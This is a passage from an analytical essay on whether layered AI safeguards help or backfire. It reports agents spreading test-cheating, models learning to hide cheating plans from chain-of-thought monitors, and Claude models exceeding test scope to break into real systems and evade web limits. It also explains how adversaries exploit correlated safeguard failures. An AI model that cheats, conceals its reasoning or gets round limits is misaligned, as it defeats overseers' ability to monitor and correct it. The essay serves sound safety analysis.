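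These studies concern factual questions and forecasts, and different models' mistakes in spotting dangerous behaviour could be more similar than the mistakes studied, or less. But the studies make it a poor default to assume that models err independently in any safeguard that consists of models checking models.

### Cheating that spreads

Models can also fail together because they influence one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents based on six leading models. The agents had to solve programming problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code would fail. They could report the fault, submit honest code that failed, or cheat, against their instructions, by writing code just to pass the faulty test.

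When working alone, 7% of agents based on one OpenAI model cheated. In teams, agents could see their teammates' earlier work and whether the automatic check had accepted it. Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. An engineer who assumed that teammates cheat independently, each at the 7% rate, would badly underestimate the chance that everyone on a team cheats.

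One sentence in the instructions could also be a common cause of failure. When Vaid told agents working alone that code passing the visible tests was accepted, 30 of 68 cheated without having seen another agent cheat. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents in teams cheated when their shared record was empty.

An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but this did not stop cheating from spreading. The cheats stayed visible in a shared record, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one there still cheated, even though it was nearly always marked as rejected.

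Vaid also built twelve networks of 256 agents, each with one agent planted to cheat in every round. Agents saw the work of six neighbours but not whether it had been accepted. Of those with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Over three rounds, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30%. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share reached only 12%.

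Cheating did not always spread. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat, so a team that included it would have had at least one dependable member in this setting. None of 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem in the networks. In another experiment, where agents moved on to a second problem within the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat during the first problem cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. The 70% rate fell to 39% when a fresh agent took over with only written notes.

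All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The results don't establish how often cheating would start and spread in ordinary work, but they suggest that developers can make failures less correlated by controlling what agents see of each other's work, without changing the models.

### An adversary who looks for the gaps

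So far the hard cases have arrived by chance, but critics of this approach object that an intelligent adversary, whether a person or a misaligned AI, would look for them. It could make safeguards fail together even if they had never done so before, so correlations measured in ordinary use would be weak evidence about the risk.

In the earlier example of easy and hard attacks, two layers missed 3.25% of attacks when only a tenth of them were hard. An adversary who can recognise the hard attacks will use only those, and the same two layers then miss 30%. If an adversary knows of an attack that gets past every layer, the layers offer no protection, however rarely that attack would occur by chance.

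People who favour layered defences reply that the adversary doesn't know exactly which safeguards it faces and can't easily find out without setting off an alarm. Some safeguards also limit the computing power or memory an AI can use, which leaves it less able to attack the others.

This reply is strongest when an AI's developers have kept some of their monitoring secret. It is weaker when companies have published their methods, because a model may have read about them in training. A system much more capable than its developers might also guess the methods they kept secret. Secrecy also prevents outside experts from checking the safeguards.

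The reply also assumes that someone acts on the alarm. Suppose an adversary has a 1% chance of getting past all the layers on each attempt. If the developers shut it down after the first failed attempt, its chance of success is 1%. If it can make a hundred independent attempts, its chance is about 63%.

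## Whether safeguards make larger failures worse

A second safeguard that always fails along with the first adds no protection, but it usually does no harm either. It generally raises the total risk only if people or AI systems behave differently because of it.

Safeguards can make larger failures worse in four ways. People may take more risks because they are better protected, as when a company lets a model handle customers' money because a monitor is watching it. People may feel protected when they are not, perhaps because a model did well on a test that measures something other than safety. Safety work may speed up AI development by making models more useful. A safeguard may hide a problem instead of removing it, if a model learns to conceal whatever its developers penalise.

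### The break-even rule

The expected amount of harm is

exposure × risk per exposure

where exposure is how often people run the risk, such as the number of miles they drive or the number of tasks they give to an AI. If a safeguard cuts the risk per exposure by a fraction k, it backfires only if exposure grows by a factor of more than 1/(1 − k).

A safeguard that halves the risk backfires only if exposure more than doubles. One that removes 90% of the risk backfires only if exposure grows more than tenfold, but one that removes 10% backfires if exposure grows by more than about 11%. A smaller increase in exposure cancels only part of the benefit. For example, if the risk halves and exposure rises by 50%, harm falls by a quarter instead of a half.

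The rule is based on the expected number of harmful events. If a disaster can happen only once, the number of systems can grow slightly more than the rule implies before the safeguard increases the total risk. For example, two independent systems that each have a 10% chance of causing the disaster have a combined chance of 19%, slightly less than one system with a 20% chance.

Economists have a more general result about fixing one fault among several. Lipsey and Lancaster (1956), in *The General Theory of Second Best*, showed that if an economy cannot meet one of the conditions for its best possible outcome, the best outcome still available generally requires violating some of the others too. Meeting one more condition while another remains unmet can therefore make things worse. For example, a monopoly that owns polluting factories produces less than competing firms would, to keep prices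 high. Breaking up the monopoly without controlling the pollution lowers prices but increases pollution, and the added harm may outweigh the benefit of cheaper goods.

An AI's unreliability may work like the monopoly, since people don't give important work to a system they can't trust. If laws are weak and companies are racing, making the system more reliable removes one of the few restraints on them. But the theorem implies only that nobody can assume in advance that correcting one fault is an improvement, not that correcting it will do harm. If the faults don't affect each other, correcting one still helps. The theorem is equally a problem for a critic who wants to drop a safeguard, because that also changes one thing in an imperfect world and could make matters worse.

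### Drivers and seat belts

Hirschman doubted that compulsory seat belts would raise the total number of deaths. The economist Sam Peltzman had already argued that American car safety rules did not lower the total. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), he studied the federal rules of the 1960s, which required seat belts, padded dashboards and other equipment. Engineering studies implied that highway deaths would have been about 20% higher without these devices. Peltzman fitted an equation to national death rates from 1947 to 1965, adjusting for factors such as income, alcohol consumption and the number of young drivers. He then used it to predict what death rates would have been over the next seven years without the new rules.

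The actual death rates were close to Peltzman's predictions. Fewer car occupants died than expected, but more pedestrians died and there were more non-fatal accidents. He concluded that people in safer cars drove more dangerously and that this cancelled the benefit almost completely. But when he compared states instead of years, he did not find the same shift of deaths from car occupants to pedestrians. Even taken at face value, his result is a complete offset rather than a backfire, because total deaths did not rise.

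*The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) used better data, with figures on belt use in every state from 1983 to 1997. States began to require seat belts at different times from 1984 onwards, so Cohen and Einav could compare changes in states that had just passed a law with changes in states that had not. They looked only at the changes in belt use that the laws produced, because people may buckle up more where the roads are dangerous, which would make a simple comparison of belt use and deaths misleading. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt raised use by about 22 percentage points, and weaker laws raised it by about 11.

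Seat belt use reduced total deaths. To test whether belted drivers took more risks, Cohen and Einav looked at deaths among people whom belts cannot protect, such as pedestrians and cyclists, and found no significant increase. The belt laws saved fewer lives than the government had predicted. Cohen and Einav estimated that raising national belt use from 68% to 90% would save roughly 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, whereas the official estimate was above 5,000. Some drivers may have become a little more careless without the study detecting it, but the effect was far too small to cancel the benefit.

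The break-even rule suggests why. American regulators estimate that a seat belt cuts a front-seat occupant's risk of death in a car crash by about 45%. Belted drivers would have to get into serious crashes about 82% more often to face the same danger as without a belt, and few people change their driving that much because they are wearing one. A belt does nothing for pedestrians, so any extra crashes leave them worse off.

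AI developers are in some ways more likely than drivers to offset a safeguard by taking more risk. A company considers its safeguards when deciding how widely to release a model, whereas a driver hardly thinks about the seat belt. Drivers also risk their own lives, while most of the people an AI could harm are outside the company. The seat belt studies show that large offsets are not inevitable, but because of these differences they are little help in estimating the size of the offset for AI.

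### Whether safety work speeds up AI

RLHF is the usual example of safety research that made AI more popular. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-3 on examples of good answers that people had written, then applied RLHF. People preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

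OpenAI used similar training for ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022. Within about two months ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million users. Google treated it as an emergency, and Microsoft committed billions of dollars more to OpenAI.

Christiano, who had helped develop RLHF at OpenAI, defended the research in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He had seen RLHF as a basic method that researchers needed to get working before tackling harder problems, such as supervising systems on tasks that people cannot judge. He argued that the research had made little difference to the pace of AI. Training on examples of good answers works nearly as well for today's products, so ChatGPT would have had much the same effect without RLHF. The more valuable RLHF became, the more certain it would have been that commercial developers would adopt it anyway.

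He also thought that holding RLHF back would have delayed AI progress less than it seemed, because people would have underestimated AI for longer, then spent money and improved their systems faster once they realized their mistake. He expected most of the useful safety work to happen when researchers can study systems close to the dangerous kind, so he considered a year of delay early on less valuable than a year later.

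Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the discussion. He thought RLHF had been important in turning language models into products, and that the investment and competitive panic after ChatGPT had sped up the whole field. On this view, safety researchers brought the rush forward, even though somebody else would have found the method eventually.

The OpenAI experiment partly supports both sides. RLHF clearly made the models more useful, but so did training on written examples alone, and people preferred the models trained only on these examples to plain GPT-3. RLHF's effect is the improvement it added beyond that training, which was real but much smaller than the comparison with plain GPT-3 suggests. We can't test whether a slightly worse ChatGPT released in 2022 would have set off the same race.

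The acceptable speed-up depends on what people would do with the extra time. Suppose there is a 20% chance of disaster if advanced AI arrives on schedule, and each year of earlier arrival adds one percentage point. A method that cuts the chance by a tenth does net harm only if it brings AI forward by more than about 2.2 years. If each lost year adds three points, the limit is about nine months. Christiano believes early years are worth relatively little, so he can accept a fairly large speed-up, while someone who hopes to use those years to pass laws cannot.

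RLHF is also an unusually commercial method. Segerie worried that interpretability could help developers build more capable systems too, but other researchers reply that nobody has yet used it to make a major advance that would not have happened anyway. Interpretability may have a more diffuse effect, which is hard to measure, because many engineers have learned from it how to think about neural networks. Better tools could also make it more useful commercially, because people generally find it easier to improve a machine they understand.

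### Systems good enough to deploy

In 2025, the physicist Michael Nielsen extended the argument about speed to all alignment work. He thinks the main danger of superintelligence is the power it gives to whoever or whatever wields it, including the power to discover a cheap, easy way to kill most of humanity. Controlling the system does not remove that danger, because people can misuse an obedient system. But alignment makes AI a better product, so companies can sell more of it and build stronger systems sooner.

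Nielsen calls alignment work a kind of "market-supplied safety". Customers want assistants that do as they ask, so companies will pay for that part of safety. Companies have much less reason to pay for keeping dangerous technologies out of reach, which protects everyone, customer or not. He expects the public institutions that should provide this protection to fall behind. In the short run, he expects people who worry about extinction to mostly seem wrong, because the early products will be good and companies will fix many of the early problems.

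Nielsen's argument has two gaps. He describes how alignment work speeds up AI but doesn't estimate by how much. Several rich companies are already racing, so losing a few safety researchers might hardly slow them. He also assumes that the methods that make a system obedient would not make it cautious. Some readers replied that developers could align a system to a principle such as refusing to develop technologies that human institutions can't handle. Nielsen expects unrestricted systems to spread anyway, because it is easier to build a system that seeks the truth about nature than to agree on which truths it should withhold. But if he is right, the strongest objection to alignment work is that it does too little, and the harm still depends on how much it speeds up AI.

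The researcher Andrew Critch argued in 2024 that no technical advance in AI is safe in itself, including advances in safety and alignment. Companies almost immediately put methods for making AI do what people want into their products and into the tools they use to build more AI. Whether these methods help humanity depends on who gets them and how they use them, so researchers need a model of how people, companies and governments will behave.

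Critch did not conclude that such work is usually harmful or that speed is always bad. He was happy that OpenAI released GPT-4 quickly, because it helped the public start to understand and deal with AI. He also noted that computing power could accumulate during a long delay, and somebody who then invented AGI could suddenly use all of it. One critic objected that Critch had described the consequences of his own beliefs, not an error in other people's reasoning. A researcher who thinks misaligned AI is far more dangerous than misuse can reasonably work on obedience without knowing who will apply the work, because it helps on average. That is true, but the researcher has made a judgement about the world outside the laboratory, which is roughly what Critch asked for.

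In the talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, AI researcher David Krueger describes how progress on alignment could increase danger, a problem he calls the "ditch of danger". Companies have no reason to deploy a badly aligned system, because it doesn't do what they want. As alignment improves, the system becomes useful before it becomes trustworthy, and then "there's a huge incentive to deploy it". The company collects the profit, but everyone shares the risk of extinction. Krueger gives the example of a system that would earn its owner a billion dollars and has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. If many people can build such systems, he says, humanity will probably not last long.

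The break-even rule shows how the ditch arises. These figures are invented:

| Stage of alignment | Share of tasks that go badly wrong | Share of all work given to AI | Share of all work that goes badly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 30% | 0.1% | 0.03% |
| Partial | 1% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Good | 0.01% | 100% | 0.01% |

Going from poor to partial alignment makes each task thirty times safer, but the AI does five hundred times as much work, so total harm rises about seventeenfold. Reaching good alignment then brings total harm below its original level. Whether a partial safeguard helps or harms can therefore depend on whether it leads to further progress.

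Krueger doubts that developers will reach the far side. He dislikes the phrase "alignment tax", another name for the safety tax, because it suggests that a company can pay a fixed amount and then have an aligned system. Much of the burden he has in mind comes from finding out whether a system is safe. For instance, people may need weeks to discuss a result and decide what to do next, while an AI working on its own successor could go ahead in milliseconds. A company loses more by waiting for people as AI becomes more capable.

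His argument fits the commercial history of chatbots fairly well, but he gives no measurements in the talk. It applies best to safeguards that make a system more useful. Filters that block dangerous requests and security for a model's weights don't make ordinary customers want the model much more. They can still increase exposure if a company's own rules forbid release without them.

### False reassurance

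OpenAI's first safety framework allowed a model's release only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, so a better safeguard made it possible to release a more dangerous model. If a company always takes as much risk as the limit allows and judges its safeguards correctly, a better safeguard leaves the total risk the same and lets the company release more useful products.

Overestimating a safeguard is more dangerous when people change their behaviour because of it. Suppose a company believes that a filter stops 90% of harm, and therefore lets ten times as many people use its model. If the filter stops only half, harm is five times as high as before the company installed it.

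Ren, Basart, Khoja and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, looked for one source of such mistakes. They combined the results of dozens of language models on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score for each model, and found that results on many safety tests closely followed that score. For TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, the correlation was about 0.8. A company could expect a better result on such a test just by training a bigger model, and could present it as progress on safety.

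But more capable models did worse on a test of dangerous knowledge because they knew more about making weapons, and resistance to some kinds of jailbreak was much less correlated with general ability. Ren and colleagues recommended that researchers report how strongly a new safety test correlates with capability, and concentrate on safety properties that do not improve just because models become more capable.

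A safety test can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with general ability. A more capable model may repeat fewer falsehoods, which benefits its users. But the score then gives little information about whether the model is safe in ways that its general ability doesn't guarantee. The study also measures only whether test scores could mislead people. Showing that they do harm would require evidence that a company released a model, or a government relaxed a rule, because of a score that meant less than it seemed to. Such evidence is scarce because companies rarely explain what they would have done if the score had been different.

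A missing test can mislead people as much as a bad one. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test for it did not yet exist. Anyone who relied on reading the model's reasoning at the time had less protection than they thought.

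A clearer case comes from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which describes four evaluations, all built by the same outside partner, in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real computer systems. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected it to the open internet. The models also ran without the protections against hacking that Anthropic adds to its released products, which is normal in such tests because they aim to find out what a model can do. Switching those protections off is reasonable only if the isolation works, so people had gone without one safeguard because they relied on another that was faulty.

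Anthropic's first search for such incidents was too reassuring. It covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three break-ins, but missed a group of tests that also had internet access. The company found a fourth break-in in August while preparing transcripts for the evaluation organisation METR. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

### Problems that developers train out of sight

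Developers who see a model misbehave often train it to stop, but the training may only teach the model to avoid detection. Wentworth has raised this concern about RLHF, where raters can penalise only the faults they notice. Training quickly removes shallow faults but leaves deeper ones, with fewer visible signs of them.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a measurement of this effect, in a passage that Cheng quotes. Google analysed a small training run, not part of any product, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally been applied to the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out. A model takes a shortcut when it exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. During the run, words connected with shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning, so anyone who watched only the reasoning would have thought that the problem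 was shrinking.

Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% at the end. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, with the unmentioned ones rising from about 11 to about 46 and the openly discussed ones falling only from about 89 to 80. A monitor that relied on the reasoning would then have missed about four times as many shortcuts as before.

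Google compared this with a similar run in which the model's thoughts were no longer visible. In that run, the model kept discussing shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty made it stop discussing them in the earlier run. The comparison is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the increase in shortcuts, because models often get better at exploiting flaws during training anyway.

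In an earlier OpenAI experiment, researchers applied the pressure on purpose and found much the same. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a setup in which a monitor read another model's chain of thought and penalised that model whenever the monitor detected a plan to cheat. Mild pressure did some good, but with more training the model learned to leave its plans out of its reasoning and kept cheating at a significant rate.

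These results support the conclusion that reading the chain of thought was useful until developers also used it to decide on rewards, which is narrower than the claim that monitoring backfires. Developers can avoid the problem by keeping the reasoning out of the grading, though it takes some discipline to see a model plan to cheat and not use the easiest means of training it to stop. Separating the two completely may also be hard, because penalising a model for its final answers may still affect the reasoning that leads up to them, and a monitor can only detect problems that are still visible in what it reads.

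### Accidents during testing

An evaluation can also do damage directly, because testers have to let a model act to find out what it does. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI deliberately gave the model internet access, as it normally did in hacking tests, and Anthropic's usual protections were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

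Milder cases have happened outside hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) sorts them into four kinds. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies, and Anthropic briefed the White House. It says these cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less serious than the break-ins.

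Some of this harm would not have happened without the tests, but the tests also prevented harm. They showed that the models would go past a limit to finish a task, and it was better to learn this from a few dozen runs than from use by millions of customers. But testers run models with fewer protections than customers get, so each test can be riskier than ordinary use. This risk grows as models become more capable, and testing a system that could cause a catastrophe during its own evaluation could do more harm than any result would justify.

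The fix for today's models has been simple. AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its hacking tests, and Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has cut off live web access in its internal evaluations. This makes the tests somewhat less realistic. A model that can reach only a copy of the web cannot misuse the real one, so testers may learn less about how it would treat real websites, and a capable model may notice that its surroundings are fake.

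## Whether safeguards make larger failures less likely

AISI and Anthropic changed how they run their tests because of what they learned from earlier tests. Under premise 3 of the dominance argument, small adjustments like these can happen but do not change how likely the larger failure is.

A safeguard's value depends heavily on this premise. In the earlier example of three dangers, people had a 10% chance of surviving the race, and an alignment safeguard raised overall survival from 4.5% to 5.4%. If the safeguard also raised the chance of surviving the race by two percentage points, to 12%, overall survival would be about 6.5%, and the safeguard's benefit would more than double. If it lowered that chance by two points, to 8%, overall survival would be 4.3%, slightly worse than with no safeguard.

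A safeguard can affect the larger failure in several ways. A test may provide evidence that leads a company to hold back a model or a government to prepare for it. A way to check compliance can make an agreement possible, since governments and companies rarely accept a limit if they can't tell whether their rivals are keeping to it. A weak rule may create an office or a regular meeting whose members later strengthen the rule. And a method that reduces the time or money that caution requires leaves developers with less to gain by skipping precautions, as in the race model.

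Refuting premise 3 requires showing that a safeguard changed somebody's behaviour and that the change made the larger failure less likely. Two treaties that began as partial measures had very different results on the second point.

### The test ban of 1963

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test spread radioactive fallout over inhabited Pacific islands and a Japanese fishing boat. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing, and governments spent the next nine years arguing about whether to ban tests separately or only as part of a wider disarmament agreement.

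The two sides swapped positions. In 1957 the Western powers would suspend tests only if countries also stopped producing material for bombs, while the Soviet Union wanted a separate test ban. By 1961 the United States and Britain were negotiating for a separate ban, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposed merging the talks into negotiations on "general and complete disarmament", under which countries would keep only the armed forces they needed to maintain order at home. The case for his proposal was close to a dominance argument, since a test ban would leave every existing weapon in place. In 1962 both superpowers presented draft treaties on general disarmament in Geneva, but neither came near adoption.

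Agreement on a test ban depended largely on whether each side could detect violations. Aircraft and ground stations could detect debris from an explosion in the atmosphere without entering the country responsible, but a small underground explosion was hard to tell from an earthquake. The United States therefore wanted inspections on Soviet territory. By early 1963 it was asking for seven a year, and Khrushchev was offering two or three. That summer, the negotiators in Moscow left underground tests out of the treaty, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed on 5 August.

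Article I of the Partial Test Ban Treaty prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but allows underground explosions as long as no radioactive debris leaves the country. The treaty did not limit the number of weapons, and France and China did not sign it. About two thirds of all American and Soviet nuclear tests took place underground after the treaty. The Soviet stockpile grew roughly tenfold before peaking in the 1980s.

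The treaty even helped to secure the underground programme. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff supported it only on conditions that included extensive underground testing, and President Kennedy accepted them to win votes in the Senate. The historian Paul Boyer, in *From Activism to Apathy* (1984), lists the treaty among the reasons the American public stopped campaigning against nuclear weapons after 1963. Fallout had frightened people more than the size of the arsenals had, and most of the fallout was now gone.

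Without the treaty, both superpowers would probably have gone on testing in the atmosphere. They had informally stopped testing in late 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961. The treaty therefore prevented much radioactive pollution. It is less clear whether it made nuclear war less likely. Marc Trachtenberg argues in *A Constructed Peace* (1999) that the treaty was part of a broader settlement in Europe, because signing it made it hard for West Germany to build its own bomb. If he is right, the treaty did affect the risk of nuclear war, but more through a political bargain than by limiting the superpowers' own weapons.

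Later agreements depended on the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 less than its supporters had hoped. Its preamble states the aim of ending all tests "for all time", and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 refers to that aim. But Ireland had been promoting a non-proliferation agreement since the late 1950s, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear plants, was founded in 1957, so governments could perhaps have concluded the 1968 treaty without the test ban. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb.

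Some of the treaty's members did try to use it as a stepping stone. Article II lets a third of the members call a conference to amend the treaty, and in January 1991 they held one to try to extend the ban to underground tests. But an amendment needs the votes of all three original signatories, and the United States and Britain were opposed. Governments had to negotiate a separate comprehensive treaty, which opened for signature in 1996 and has still not come into force.

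### The Montreal Protocol

In the 1970s, chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In March 1985 governments signed a convention in Vienna that provided for research but set no limits. Two months later British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Governments then negotiated the Montreal Protocol, which they signed in September 1987, and tightened it twice in the next five years. These were the targets for richer countries, measured against 1986 levels:

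| Meeting | CFCs | Halons (used in fire extinguishers) |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, September 1987 | Freeze from mid-1989, 20% cut from mid-1993, 50% cut from mid-1998 | Freeze from 1992 |
| London, June 1990 | 50% cut by 1995, 85% by 1997, complete phase-out by 2000 | 50% cut by 1995, phase-out by 2000 |
| Copenhagen, November 1992 | 75% cut by 1994, phase-out by 1996 | Phase-out by 1994 |

Developing countries had ten more years to meet the original targets, and in London the richer countries set up a fund to help them pay for substitutes. The phase-outs had exceptions for essential uses such as asthma inhalers.

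A critic could fairly have called the Montreal Protocol's 1987 targets inadequate, because chlorine in the upper atmosphere would have kept rising if everyone had met them and done nothing more. But Article 6 required members to review the controls at least every four years, starting in 1990, with help from expert panels. Article 2 let a two-thirds majority representing at least half of world consumption tighten the limits on chemicals the protocol already covered, and the new limits would bind every member without a new round of ratification. Article 4 restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, so a country could not easily gain by refusing to join.

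The protocol also made substitutes for CFCs a business opportunity. Manufacturers had been reluctant to invest in them while CFCs were cheap and legal, but now they expected limits. In March 1988 the largest producer, DuPont, said it would stop making CFCs. Edward Parson, in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), gives much of the credit for the later cuts to the expert panels, where engineers from companies that used the chemicals worked out how quickly they could replace them.

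In *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?* (2009), Newman and colleagues simulated a world without controls, in which production grew by 3% a year. By 2065 that world had lost about two thirds of its ozone. The simulation overstates what the protocol alone achieved, because some countries had already banned CFCs in spray cans and might have gone further on their own. Even so, scattered national rules seem unlikely to have produced a worldwide phase-out so quickly.

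The voting rules explain part of the difference between the treaties, since no single government could block a tighter limit on CFCs, while any of three governments could block a wider test ban. Cutting CFCs by half also forced companies to develop the substitutes they would need for a complete phase-out, so each cut made the next one cheaper. Moving nuclear tests underground let the weapons laboratories continue testing and brought no one closer to doing without tests. In addition, new evidence of ozone damage kept appearing after 1987, whereas the test ban removed the harm that had alarmed the public.

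Probably the most important difference is that governments wanted nuclear weapons, whereas nobody wanted CFCs for their own sake. Better voting rules would not have persuaded governments to give up testing. AI is more like the weapons, because companies and governments want the most capable systems for themselves. It resembles CFCs only to the extent that researchers can offer a safer system that does the same job.

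### Holding back Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its model Claude Mythos Preview to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it let a limited number of organisations that maintain important software use the model for defensive work only. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) attributes the decision to tests in which the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help.

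Evidence from testing led Anthropic to impose the restriction even though, according to a footnote, its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it. The company had concluded that the catastrophic risks covered by the policy remained low. It based that conclusion partly on staff judgement, because the model had reached the top of many of the company's more objective tests.

Without those tests, Anthropic might still have been careful. It had seen early signs during training that the model would be very capable, and for the first time it held a 24-hour review before letting staff use a new model widely. But if it had been wary only in a general way, it would have had less reason to give software companies access first. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, argues that selling access to anyone with a credit card would have given attackers a way into essentially all the world's software.

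AISI tested the model that month and confirmed that it was unusual. It was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, and it succeeded in three of ten attempts. The next best model completed 16 steps on average.

The restriction provided only a limited delay, however. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon reached a similar level in the same institute's tests, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Models that anyone can download were also catching up faster. AISI found in 2025 that they were six to ten months behind the best closed models at hacking, and The Decoder later put the lag at about four months. AISI regards this lag as time in which defenders with the strongest models can prepare.

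Defenders seem to have used the window. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had issued fixes at record rates since June, and that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Martin does not say how many of the fixes came from Project Glasswing. Two months later, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that attacks using AI had increased markedly since September. The attackers exploited well-known weaknesses, often with cheap, downloadable models, so keeping Mythos from the public could not have stopped them.

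#### The release in June

On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing the restriction, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to everyone. Separate AI systems called classifiers screen for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic set the classifiers to be cautious, so they also catch some harmless requests. In early data, more than 95% of sessions never triggered them. Anthropic gave a version without the hacking safeguards, Claude Mythos 5, only to selected defenders.

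The same testing can be read as making release easier. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that Anthropic had gone from finding no existing safeguard sufficient to selling a public version in less than three months. In April, Anthropic had said it hoped to release such a model once its safeguards were strong enough. In the month before the launch, it doubled the number of people working on the problem, then cited their results as grounds for going ahead. Outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, without finding one. AISI had made some progress towards one in a brief trial.

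On this reading, Anthropic would have kept the model from the public for longer without the classifiers. That is plausible, but by June GPT-5.5 could already do much of the same work, so a longer delay at Anthropic would have reduced the danger less than it would have in April.

Three days after the launch, the US government restricted foreigners' access to both models, after Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality, so it cut off everybody. It first responded that the bypass was narrow and that other public models could find the same flaws (reproduced in Willison, 2026). After further tests, Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tried, including some much weaker ones, could write the one piece of attack code in Amazon's report. The government lifted the restriction on 30 June, after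 Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time.

This is the clearest case of a test stopping a release, but by Anthropic's account the finding did not justify the response. Officials can act on a test result without knowing how much action is appropriate. Anthropic and several other companies are now drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, based on how much ability a jailbreak unlocks, how many tasks it helps with, how easily an attacker could use it and how easily others could discover it. A scale that companies and governments both accept would make it easier to agree on when a developer has to act. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to new models and safeguards, and called for binding rules that apply equally to all leading developers.

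### The December hacking tests

AISI built harder tests after Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones. It spent five months designing and securing a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with no deliberate way in. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, it reported that both OpenAI models had broken into the network in every run they completed. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives these figures:

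| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models worked without human help, but AISI had switched off OpenAI's protections against hacking. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that there was no security team to notice an attack and that a mistake in the set-up gave the models a head start. Attacking a well-run company with the public version would be much harder.

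These results came too late to stop OpenAI from launching GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI tested the model from 10 to 13 November, and the launch followed within days. OpenAI had rated the model "Critical" for hacking before launching it, and AISI said its tests supported that rating. Without the tests, OpenAI would very likely have made the same decision, but outsiders would have had to take the company's word for how capable the model was.

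OpenAI's own tests had more influence on the earlier model, Astra. In August they led the company to slow the model's release and test its safeguards more heavily. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that by September the company was planning a broad release anyway, with the strongest hacking abilities limited at first to trusted testers. The tests delayed the model and changed who could use which parts of it, but they also gave OpenAI a way to release a model with a Critical rating. Someone who thinks no company should sell such a model could reasonably say that the tests made the release easier.

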